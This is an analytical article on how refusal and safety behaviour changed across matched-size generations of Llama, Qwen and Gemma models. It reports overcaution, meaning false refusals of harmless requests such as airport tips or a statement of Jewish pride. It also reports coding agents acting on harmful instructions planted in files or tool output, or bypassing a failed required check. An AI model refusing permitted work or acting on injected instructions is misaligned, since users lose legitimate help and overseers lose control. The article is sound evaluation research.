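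Qwen2 scored considerably higher than Qwen1.5. At 7B, the base model's MMLU score rose from 61.0 to 70.3 and its MATH score from 20.3 to 44.2. The chat model's IFEval score rose from 38.3 to 54.7 but stayed far below Llama 3 8B's 72.1. Such gains are best calculated from scores in a single document, because reported scores for the same model can differ. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the release post gives Qwen1.5 7B 37.4, while Yang and colleagues give it 51.6. Qwen2 7B scores 65.9, so the gain is either 28.5 or 14.3 points.

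### From online DPO to GRPO

The Qwen1.5 post names DPO and PPO as techniques behind the chat models, without indicating which sizes received which.

Qwen2 had two stages of DPO training. The offline stage used a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online stage, the current model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and worst, and the model was trained on that pair with DPO. Qwen2.5 kept an offline DPO stage and replaced the online one with GRPO.

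Online DPO and GRPO both score newly generated answers, but GRPO uses more of the scores. If four answers score 4, 3, 1 and 0, online DPO learns only from the first and last. GRPO uses all four, giving them advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

For refusals, what each stage trained may matter more. Qwen2.5 used offline DPO for skills that a reward model has trouble judging, such as reasoning and factuality, and GRPO for harmlessness, truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and avoiding bias. Yang and colleagues describe no such split for Qwen2, for which they synthesised both SFT examples and preference pairs on safety, among other subjects. The switch to GRPO is therefore confounded with different safety data, possibly applied at different stages.

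The amount of SFT data at least doubled. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists eight areas that the additional examples were meant to strengthen, including long texts, mathematics, coding and structured data, but not safety.

### Little published evidence on harmlessness

Qwen1.5's release post reports no safety tests and doesn't describe any safety training. The tests in its section on aligning the models with human preferences, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, use a language model to rate the general quality of answers.

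For Qwen2, the team wrote down principles to follow and principles to avoid, then had language models produce answers that obeyed or violated them. The team used these answers to build SFT examples and preference pairs. Yang and colleagues tested the 72B chat model on multilingual prompts that tend to get round safety training. The share of harmful responses was zero for illegal behaviour, 2.41% for fraud, 2.47% for privacy and 22.91% for pornography. GPT-4 was less than one percentage point worse in three categories and equal in the fourth. The team does not give the number of prompts, so it is hard to tell whether such small differences are meaningful. The test did not cover the 7B model or Qwen1.5, and it included no harmless prompts, so it gives no false refusal rate.

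The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives safety scores for reward models but not for chat models. A good score means that a reward model can distinguish safer answers from less safe ones, which is useful in training, but it doesn't show whether the chat model learned to produce the safer answers. None of these documents compares refusals between two generations, so that evidence has to come from outside researchers.

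### Each generation helps to make the next one's data

Meta used Llama 2 to help select web text for Llama 3. The Qwen team went further and also used older models to generate some of the training text. For Qwen2, Yang and colleagues used earlier Qwen models to remove low-quality documents and synthesise new text. For Qwen2.5, the team used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to filter the text, sort it by subject so that it could be rebalanced, and generate more.

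The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the practice at a much larger scale. A version of Qwen2.5 that can read images extracted text from PDF documents, and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model cleaned it up. Qwen2.5 and its specialised mathematics and coding versions also generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code, which is at least a twentieth of Qwen3's 36 trillion pretraining tokens. In post-training, Qwen2.5 72B's chat model scored Qwen3's answers against reference answers.

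A chat model's post-training affects what it writes and possibly what it judges to be good text. In the notation used earlier, with $g$ for the generation and $W$ for the text collected from outside sources, the content of the next pretraining dataset is

$$Q_{g+1} = h(W_{g+1}, Q_g, P_g)$$

Part of $P_g$, the old post-training, thus reaches the new base model through its data. If the older chat model adds warnings to medical answers, and the team has it write a million such answers for pretraining, the new base model learns to predict the warnings before any fine-tuning. The same could happen with refusals, unless the developers filter them out. The Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 reports don't give the share of synthetic text or its content, so the extent of this effect is unknown.

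Yang and colleagues also mixed instruction data, which pairs tasks with good answers, directly into Qwen2's pretraining, and they mention that earlier Qwen models had it too. A Qwen "base model" has therefore already had training similar to SFT, which may be one reason even Qwen1.5 base models refuse some harmful requests. This also weakens any experiment that assumes the base model has had no instruction training. Giving the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 base models identical post-training would remove the difference in $P$ but not whatever the earlier post-training had contributed to $Q$.

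### Which sizes recur

Only three dense sizes, 0.5B, 7B and 72B, appear in all three generations. (In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token.)

| Approximate size | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.5B | 0.5B | 0.5B | 0.6B |
| 1.5B | 1.8B | 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.7B |
| 3–4B | 4B | none | 3B | 4B |
| 7B | 7B | 7B | 7B | 8B |
| 14B | 14B | none | 14B | 14B |
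| 32B | 32B | none | 32B | 32B |
| 72B | 72B | 72B | 72B | none |
| 110B | 110B | none | none | none |

At 14B and 32B, a researcher can compare Qwen1.5, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but has to skip Qwen2, so the step from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 combines two changes of recipe. The 72B series ends with Qwen2.5.

Qwen3 keeps most of the earlier sizes, but its post-training is of a different kind. The models can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, so a tester must choose a mode. The dense models up to 14B were also distilled from a larger teacher, either Qwen3 32B or the 235B flagship. They were trained first on the teacher's answers, then on their own, with their token probabilities moved towards the teacher's. If Qwen3 8B refuses differently from Qwen2.5 7B, it may have inherited the behaviour from a model at least four times its size. Comparing the two generations at 32B avoids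 that complication, since Qwen3 32B was itself a teacher.

Equal size also no longer implies similar ability. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds the Qwen3 1.7B base model comparable to Qwen2.5 3B, 4B to 7B, 8B to 14B, 14B to 32B, and 32B to 72B. A researcher who wants to hold ability fixed would compare, for example, Qwen3 32B with Qwen2.5 72B.

A new matched series emerged at 27B in 2026. The AI bench's *Qwen 3.6-27B* (2026) dates that model to 22 April and names Qwen3.5 27B as its predecessor. Qwen3.8 27B followed on 14 August, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026). Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B*, a download page with a copy of the developer's description, says Qwen3.8 builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5. These models are closer in size than the 7B and 8B models were, but they do not extend the older text-only series because they also process images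 and video.

Model sizes in Google's Gemma family have changed more between generations. The first generation had a 7B model and the second a 9B one, an increase of 29%, and later models have 12B and 31B parameters. The family's best match is between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which both have a 27B model.

### Total and active parameters

Alibaba did not stop making large models after Qwen2.5 72B. It moved them to a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks called experts. For every token, a small gating network $G$ scores the experts, and only the $k$ highest-scoring ones process it:

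$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(G(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}_k(p)} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's internal representation, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the softmax turns the gate's scores into weights $p_i$ that add up to 1. The total parameter count includes all experts, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token.

Qwen2's mixture-of-experts model, 57B-A14B, shows how the two counts come about. Each of its 28 layers has 64 experts from which the gate picks 8, and a further 8 shared experts that process every token. An expert has about 27.5 million parameters. Attention and the vocabulary tables, which every token can draw on, add 1.9 billion:

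$$\text{total} \approx 28 \times 72 \times 27.5\text{M} + 1.9\text{B} \approx 57\text{B}$$

$$\text{active} \approx 28 \times 16 \times 27.5\text{M} + 1.9\text{B} \approx 14\text{B}$$

Yang and colleagues expected this model to perform like a dense model of about 30 billion parameters, which matches neither its total nor its active parameter count. They built it from Qwen2 7B by copying that model's feed-forward layers to create the experts, resetting half of each expert's parameters to random values, and training the result on another 4.5 trillion tokens.

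The active share has since fallen, as these published counts show.

| Model | Total | Active | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14B | 2.7B | 19% |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57B | 14B | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402B | 17B | 4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 4% |
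| Qwen3.8 flagship | 2,400B | 95B | 4% |

The Qwen1.5 parameter counts come from Qwen's model card, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Alibaba Cloud gives the counts for Qwen3.5. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) reports the total count for the Qwen3.8 flagship, and 智东西 reports the active count. Neither Llama 4 model in the table has a counterpart of the same design in Llama 3.1, so the 70B comparison does not continue in Llama 4 either.

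"Same size" can therefore mean the same total or the same active parameter count. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token takes. Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly the same total as Qwen2.5 32B but about as many active parameters as Qwen2.5 3B. Its pretraining took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the $6ND$ rule, using the active count for $N$, which is close to the figure for Qwen2.5 7B. Any of these three Qwen2.5 models is a defensible partner for a same-size comparison, and the choice could decide whether the newer model looks safer or less safe. Among newer models, the closest match to Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the AI bench dates to April 2026. It has about the same active count and a total about 15% larger.

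## How did refusal of harmful and harmless requests change?

On most tests, Llama 3 and 3.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Llama 2 and complied with more harmful ones. Qwen's 7B models refused few harmless requests in any generation, and later generations complied with fewer harmful ones. Google's later Gemma models refused more requests of both kinds. The size of these changes depends heavily on what researchers asked the models and how they counted the answers. For one pair of models, two teams got opposite results from the same prompts.

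### Harmful requests

Xie and colleagues gave 56 chat models the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories. They used a 7B model, fine-tuned on human labels, to judge whether each response gave substantial help. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, compliance rose from 14% to 22% at the small size and from 12% to 35% at 70B. If the 440 instructions were a random sample of unsafe requests, each increase would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Randomness in the models' answers also made little difference, since the Llama 3 rates were 23% and 36% when the models always chose the most probable next token instead of drawing at random from the likely ones.

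In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found a change in the same direction using different prompts. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrite each one as five milder prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The team used about 80,000 prompts that passed to test false refusal and over 600 that failed to test harmful compliance. On the second set, with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2 accepted 0.4% of prompts at 7B and 0.3% at 70B. Llama 3 accepted 5.0% at 8B and 21.3% at 70B, and Llama 3.1 accepted 9.0% and 30.0% at those same sizes.

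In both studies the 70B models changed much more than the small ones. The two Llama 2 sizes were about equally cautious, but Llama 3 70B complied far more often than Llama 3 8B. Part of the reason may be that Meta gave its 8B models a larger share of safety data, although it documents this only for Llama 3.1.

A model can also become more compliant because it understands more. Xie and colleagues translated their instructions into several languages, and Llama 3 8B's compliance rose from 22% in English to 60% in Malayalam and 55% in Tamil. They did not report this test for Llama 2. Compliance for Vicuna 7B v1.5, a chat model that other developers built on Llama 2, fell from 35% in English to 8% in Malayalam and 13% in Tamil. Vicuna handles these languages poorly, and a confused answer counts as a refusal. Some of the refusals recorded for older models outside English may therefore reflect poor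 comprehension rather than caution.

### Which harmful requests the newer models answer

Some SORRY-Bench categories cover serious harms, while others cover requests on which developers' policies differ. Across the 56 models, the average compliance rate is 9 to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but 74 to 80% for legal advice, promoting a religion and promoting an ethical belief. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the only model that refuses all the requests for legal advice. If a developer decides to allow such advice, its model's compliance rate will rise, although few people would call the new model more dangerous.

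GPT-4o complied with 30% of the instructions, compared with 11% for a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though OpenAI had invested more in GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues trace the increase to OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which permit discussion of adult topics but not erotica. GPT-4o mostly gives advice on adult topics but still refuses every request for sexually explicit content.

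The mix of categories in SORRY-Bench limits how much of the Llama increase such policies can explain. Five of the 44 categories concern unqualified advice, for example on legal or medical questions. They contain 50 instructions, or 11% of the total. Even if Llama 2 70B had refused all 50 and Llama 3 70B had answered all 50, that would account for only 11 of the 23 points by which compliance rose, so at least half of the increase at 70B came from other categories. At the small size, advice could account for the whole increase of eight points. Another 15 categories cover potentially inappropriate topics, which range from adult advice and political beliefs to extremist content. Together with advice, these could account for the whole increase at both sizes, so the overall rates are compatible with no increase in help with crimes or hate speech.

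The results by category from Cui and colleagues are more informative. The table shows the percentage of toxic prompts each model accepted in seven of the ten categories.

| Category | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.3 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 68.5 |
| Privacy | 1.6 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 29.5 |
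| Deception | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Illegal | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 26.0 |
| Violence | 1.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Hate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 24.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| All ten | 0.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 21.3 | 30.0 |

Refusal changed most on sexual topics at both sizes. The published percentages imply that Llama 3 8B accepted 34 toxic prompts, 17 of them sexual. One example from the sexual category asks for discreet ways to have sex in public, a milder request than the violence example, which asks for a tutorial on making a tear gas grenade. Much of the change at the small size could therefore come from a more relaxed policy on sex.

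That explanation does not work at 70B. Only about 30% of the prompts that Llama 3 70B accepted were sexual, and acceptance also rose substantially for deception, violence and hate. Llama 3 70B still rarely helped with illegal acts, but Llama 3.1 70B often did. Refusal of self-harm requests hardly changed in any model. Each category has between 30 and 92 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points between two models mean little.

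### Harmless requests that look dangerous

According to Ollama's *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024), a post by the makers of a program for running models on one's own computer, Llama 3 makes less than a third as many false refusals as Llama 2. The post gives no method for this figure. In one of its examples, Llama 2 7B declined to help "kill time at the airport", saying it could not encourage illegal or unethical activities, including harm to oneself or others. Llama 3 8B suggested exploring the shops and restaurants.

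Cui and colleagues measured a drop of similar size on their 80,000 harmless prompts. False refusals fell from 16.5% to 6.8% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and proportionally further, from 13.9% to 2.2%, between the 70B models. Llama 3 8B still refused requests that touch on illegal acts most often, at 19.3%, down from 34.1% for Llama 2 7B. The largest proportional fall was on sexual topics, from 16.1% to 3.8%. The newer models also refused toxic sexual prompts less often, which again suggests a change of policy on the subject.

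Al Hasan and Biswas used the same benchmark in their audit and got a different answer. Like Cui and colleagues, they had the models always pick the most probable token. They ran the models on their own hardware and used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The table shows both teams' percentages, with a dash where a team reports no figure.

| Model | Harmless refused (Cui and colleagues) | Harmless refused (Al Hasan and Biswas) | Toxic accepted (Cui and colleagues) | Toxic answered unsafely (Al Hasan and Biswas) |
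|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5 | 10.38 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 | 11.12 | 5.0 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 3.67 | 9.0 | 0.46 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.4 | 0.85 | 15.0 | 4.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | – | 2.91 | – | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 0.80 | – | 0.16 |

Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, false refusals fell by more than half in one study and rose slightly in the other, most likely because the two teams detected refusals differently. For the full set of 80,000 prompts, Cui and colleagues searched for typical opening phrases. Some of these, such as "It's important to note" and "I must emphasize", may introduce a lecture followed by a real answer, so the search would inflate the count for a model that lectures often. The list also includes "I cannot provide" and "I cannot assist", but neither matches "I cannot create a website", the opening of a false refusal that Al Hasan and Biswas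 quote from Llama 3 8B. The list could therefore overcount refusals in one generation and undercount them in the next. Cui and colleagues checked their method against GPT-4 on samples for several models and found that its refusal rate was 2.4 points too low for Llama 3 70B, but they report no such check for Llama 2 or Llama 3 8B.

The studies agree more closely on Llama 3.1. In the audit, its false refusal rate is about a third of Llama 2's. Cui and colleagues tested it only on a smaller set of difficult harmless prompts, not the full set. With GPT-4 as the judge, they recorded refusal rates of 87.4% for Llama 2 7B, 69.3% for Llama 3 8B and 31.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on the smaller set.

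The two teams' figures for toxic prompts differ by a factor of almost 20 for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly because they count different things. Cui and colleagues count every toxic prompt that a model accepts. Al Hasan and Biswas count only responses with unsafe content, so a careful answer to a toxic prompt does not count against the model. By their definition, the rate rises only from 0.30% for Llama 2 to 0.46% for Llama 3.1, or from two to three unsafe responses on the benchmark's 655 toxic prompts.

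### Rating a text in the role of a persona

Some false refusals have nothing to do with requests for dangerous information. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models by telling them to take on a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then label a text. The 15 personas were defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The three tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how polite a text was, and rate how offensive a text was. Pairing the personas with nine wordings of the instructions gave 135 combinations, and the team drew ten at random for each text. In total, each model received 30,000 logic prompts, 50,000 politeness prompts and 47,010 offensiveness prompts.

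The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model declined to give a rating.

| Model | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.08 | 76.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.59 | 23.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 6.12 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.16 | 2.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 11.86 | 17.27 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.04 | 0.18 |
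| Gemma 2 2B | 0.72 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.71 | 13.18 |

Llama 2 7B refused to rate three quarters of the texts for offensiveness. That rate fell by 53 percentage points with Llama 3 8B, and it fell again with Llama 3.1. At the small size, the 53-point fall is the largest drop in false refusals between Llama 2 and Llama 3 in any of these studies. Llama 2 7B also refused 8.87% of the logic questions, while Llama 3 8B refused 0.06%.

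Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also ran the offensiveness task without personas. Llama 2 13B, which refused 87% of the prompts with a persona, still refused about 75% without one, so most of its refusals came from the task or the texts. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 23% with a persona to about 9% without one. Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B refused almost nothing without a persona, so the persona had triggered nearly all their refusals. The drop from 17.27% to zero between Qwen1.5 32B and Qwen2.5 32B is therefore evidence about role-play with sensitive identities and may be weak evidence about ordinary requests.

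Refusal rates also varied with the persona. On average over politeness and offensiveness, the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 47.85% of prompts with a Black persona and 41.49% with a white one. Across all 16 models, the refusal rate for an able-bodied persona was 4.24%. Qwen1.5 32B refused most often with non-binary and transgender personas, at around 15%.

The study identified refusals by their opening words, so it also counted responses that have little to do with safety, such as a model saying that it is an AI without personal opinions or that it needs more context. The test shows that newer Llama models are much more willing to do a harmless but sensitive task. It doesn't show how their compliance with harmful requests changed, because it contains no harmful requests.

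### Statements about social groups

The small Llama models did not improve on one test. Al Hasan and Biswas ran ToxiGen, BOLD and XSTest. ToxiGen contains about 250,000 machine-generated statements about 13 social groups, half of them hateful and half harmless. BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia articles about people of different genders, races, professions and beliefs. XSTest includes harmless prompts that share words with dangerous ones.

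| Model | False refusals, BOLD (%) | False refusals, XSTest (%) | False refusals, ToxiGen (%) | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.87 | 9.78 | 6.62 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.80 | 4.22 | 17.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 3.78 | 8.61 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.20 | 2.44 | 3.24 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.12 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 3.32 | 0.01 |

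False refusals on ToxiGen rose from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, which refused 17% of the harmless statements. Llama 3.1 8B refused half as many, still two percentage points more than Llama 2 7B. ToxiGen has around 125,000 harmless statements, so the margins of error are about 0.2 points, much smaller than these differences.

ToxiGen's format probably explains part of the contrast with the other results. Many of its prompts are statements with no request, whereas the persona study always gave the model a definite task. In one ToxiGen prompt, the writer says that Judaism is their heritage and identity and that they are proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B answered that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Without a clear task, a model has to infer what the user wants, and a mention of an ethnic or religious group can be enough to make it refuse. Llama 3.1 8B still refused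 16.32% of the harmless statements about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos.

In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, the false refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B is about a seventeenth of Llama 2 7B's on BOLD and less than half of it on XSTest. They describe refusal and compliance as stable within a family across generations and illustrate this with ToxiGen, but the BOLD and XSTest figures fit that description less well. The description better fits the contrast between families, since all three Qwen models refuse less than the Llama model of the same period on each of these tests.

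The XSTest percentages are probably too low for every model. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, but the 9.78% reported for Llama 2 7B is not a whole number of them. It matches 44 of 450, the total including the unsafe prompts, and the other XSTest rates in the table are also multiples of 1/450. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by 450 instead of 250, the true rates are 1.8 times as high, for example 17.6% for Llama 2 7B and 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of the models would stay the same.

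Harmful compliance on ToxiGen rose from 0.03% for Llama 2 7B to 0.11% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a different judge, Qwen2.5 32B, the Llama 3.1 8B rate was 1.12%. Its refusal rates on this test were nearly the same under both judges, at 8.61% and 8.71%, so this audit's false refusal rates are more dependable than its harmful compliance rates.

### Qwen and Gemma

The 7B Qwen models came to give fewer unsafe answers without a lasting increase in false refusals. In the audit, Qwen1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 4.30% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, or about 28. Qwen2 7B gave about two and Qwen2.5 7B gave one. The drop from 28 to two is far too large to be chance, but the drop from two to one could easily be.

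False refusals on OR-Bench rose from 0.85% to 2.91% with Qwen2 and fell to 0.80% with Qwen2.5, and XSTest and the offensiveness task show the same pattern. Qwen2's added caution thus made it slightly less helpful, which Qwen2.5 corrected while keeping harmful compliance low. Meta had to reduce false refusals because Llama 2 refused so often, whereas Alibaba started with Qwen1.5, which rarely refused, and had to reduce harmful compliance.

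No single team has compared the 72B Qwen models. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen1.5 72B refused 5.1% of the 80,000 harmless prompts and accepted 5.6% of the toxic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Qwen2.5 72B refused 0.32% of harmless prompts and accepted no toxic ones. But the two studies report such different figures for Qwen1.5 7B that the gap between the 72B models could come entirely from differences in measurement.

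Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma, so newer models do not always refuse less. On the difficult harmless prompts of Cui and colleagues, the false refusal rate rose from 26.3% for Gemma 7B to 80.0% for Gemma 2 9B, while acceptance of toxic prompts fell from 14.5% to 2.0%. The persona study also found more false refusals in Gemma 2, including between the two models labeled 2B. An explanation based only on newer training methods or more training text would have to account for why refusals fell in Llama but rose in Gemma.

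### Are false refusals and harmful compliance linked?

In Cui and colleagues' study of 32 models from eight families, models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates put the models in the same order. However, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between false refusals and harmful compliance in their 21 models.

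These results conflict less than they appear to. Cui and colleagues correlate two refusal rates, and a model that refuses readily in general will have higher rates of both. Al Hasan and Biswas correlate refusals with unsafe content, which a model can keep low by answering carefully instead of refusing, as Qwen2.5 7B does. Al Hasan and Biswas also tested several small regional models, whereas Cui and colleagues tested mostly the flagship families of large developers.

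Neither correlation describes how one developer's models change between versions. Llama and Gemma each improved on either harmful compliance or false refusals and got worse on the other, and the failure that became rarer in one family became more common in the other. The Qwen 7B series ended with less harmful compliance than it started with and no more false refusals, at least on OR-Bench.

### Does Llama 3 strike a better balance than Llama 2?

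Meta presented Llama 3 as balancing helpfulness and safety better than Llama 2, and claimed in the model card that it refuses far fewer harmless prompts. The comparative safety results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* don't test this claim. They come from Meta's internal tests of the 405B model, a size that Llama 2 never had. The outside studies are therefore the main evidence for the sizes that both generations share.

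Fewer false refusals alone would not establish a better balance, since a model could achieve them by refusing less of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates the two possibilities. Its measure of discrimination is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{harmful}}) - \Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{harmless}})$$

where $r_{\text{harmful}}$ and $r_{\text{harmless}}$ are the refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a $d'$ of 0. If a model becomes more lenient without getting better at telling the prompts apart, both rates fall and $d'$ stays the same. Applied to the toxic prompts and the difficult harmless prompts of Cui and colleagues, the formula gives these values:

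| Model | Difficult harmless prompts refused (%) | Toxic prompts refused (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.4 | 99.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 95.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 91.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0 | 99.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0 | 70.0 | 2.4 |

By this measure, Llama 3 was more lenient than Llama 2 but no better at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. The Llama 2 values are based on only two or three accepted toxic prompts, so the apparent decline from 1.5 to 1.1 at the small size is not reliable. Llama 3 also does no better if the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts is used instead, as $d'$ then falls from 3.6 to 3.1 at the small size and from 3.8 to 2.8 at 70B.

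Llama 3.1 appears to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, and the gain is large at 70B. This would fit Meta's documented use of borderline prompts in training Llama 3.1. But part of the gain may come from how Cui and colleagues chose the difficult prompts. They kept harmless prompts that at least three of the leading models had refused, which raises the refusal rates of the models used for the selection. They first released the benchmark in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1, so the selection is likely to favour the newer models.

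The prompts also seem to have changed. The percentages for Llama 2 and Llama 3 fit a set with 47 difficult prompts about harassment, and those for Llama 3.1 fit one with 41. The whole set appears to have shrunk by about a seventh. Even if Llama 3.1 8B had refused every dropped prompt, its refusal rate would have been about 41%, well below Llama 3 8B's 69.3%.

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas supports the same ranking with a different judge and the full set of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused slightly more harmless prompts than Llama 2 7B and gave slightly more unsafe answers to toxic ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.7 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than Llama 2 7B, but gave about three more unsafe answers to the 655 toxic prompts. These results support Meta's claim of a better balance more strongly for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 3.

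## Do newer models of the same size behave more safely under attack and as agents?

The best-matched comparison clearly favours the newer model. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, each with 27 billion parameters, as coding agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running commands, so its mistakes can delete data or leak passwords. Across 812 combinations of task and software, Qwen3.5 alone caused harm in 310, and Qwen3.8 alone caused harm in five. Other pairs of models and other tests show smaller or less consistent changes.

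### Two 27B Qwen models on the same tasks

The benchmark has 212 software-engineering tasks, each with a trap. In some, the user asks for something prohibited. In others, the agent finds a harmful instruction or a misleading signal in a file, a search result or command output. One task is to merge a code change, but a required check has failed and the agent has no permission to alter it, so the safe response is to stop. After each run, a program inspects files, databases and logs to check whether harm occurred, so the verdict does not depend on a judge model.

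An agent can also avoid harm because it is too weak to do the work. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues gave each task a harmless twin that requires similar skills. In the twin of the merge task, the checks pass and the agent may go ahead. Every agent attempted each task and each twin four times, and a task counts towards an agent's score only if the agent completed the twin every time. The attack success rate for agent $A$ is

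$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{|E_A|} \sum_{i \in E_A} \max_{k=1,\dots,4} z_{i,k}$$

where $E_A$ is the set of tasks that count, and $z_{i,k}$ is 1 if run $k$ of task $i$ caused harm and 0 if it did not. A single harmful run out of four is enough to count the task as a failure.

The team ran both models in five harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and gives it standing instructions.

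| Harness | Attack success, Qwen3.5 27B (%) | Attack success, Qwen3.8 27B (%) | Twins completed, Qwen3.5 27B (%) | Twins completed, Qwen3.8 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | 92.4 | 47.8 | 88.7 | 92.5 |
| Codex | 89.8 | 51.9 | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| Claude Code | 88.2 | 42.8 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| OpenCode | 81.0 | 46.9 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| Pi | 85.1 | 44.7 | 85.4 | 91.5 |

Both models completed the twin reliably in 812 of the 1,060 combinations of task and harness. Both caused harm at least once in 388 of these, only the older model did in 310, only the newer model did in five, and neither did in 109. Attack success on this matched set therefore fell from 86% to 48%. Where both models caused harm, the average share of harmful runs fell from 96.1% to 76.2%. The same tasks recur across harnesses, so these are not 812 independent observations. But if the two models were equally safe, we would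 expect the counts of 310 and five to be roughly equal.

Feng and colleagues describe the comparison as conditional on the observed outcomes and say that it does not isolate the causal effect of training. The matched set depends on which twins both models completed, and the group of 388 depends on which runs caused harm. No one varied one part of the training recipe while keeping the rest fixed. The team suspects that post-training matters most, because Qwen3.7-Max beats Qwen3.8 27B on several general benchmarks but had attack success rates of 70 to 78%. This makes general ability an unlikely explanation for the newer model's safety, but it doesn't rule out a change in the pretraining data.

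The models also ran at different temperatures in four harnesses, which used each model's default of 0.6 for Qwen3.5 and 1.0 for Qwen3.8. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token. In Mini-SWE-agent, both models ran at 0.6 and attack success still fell by 45 points, so temperature does not explain the improvement.

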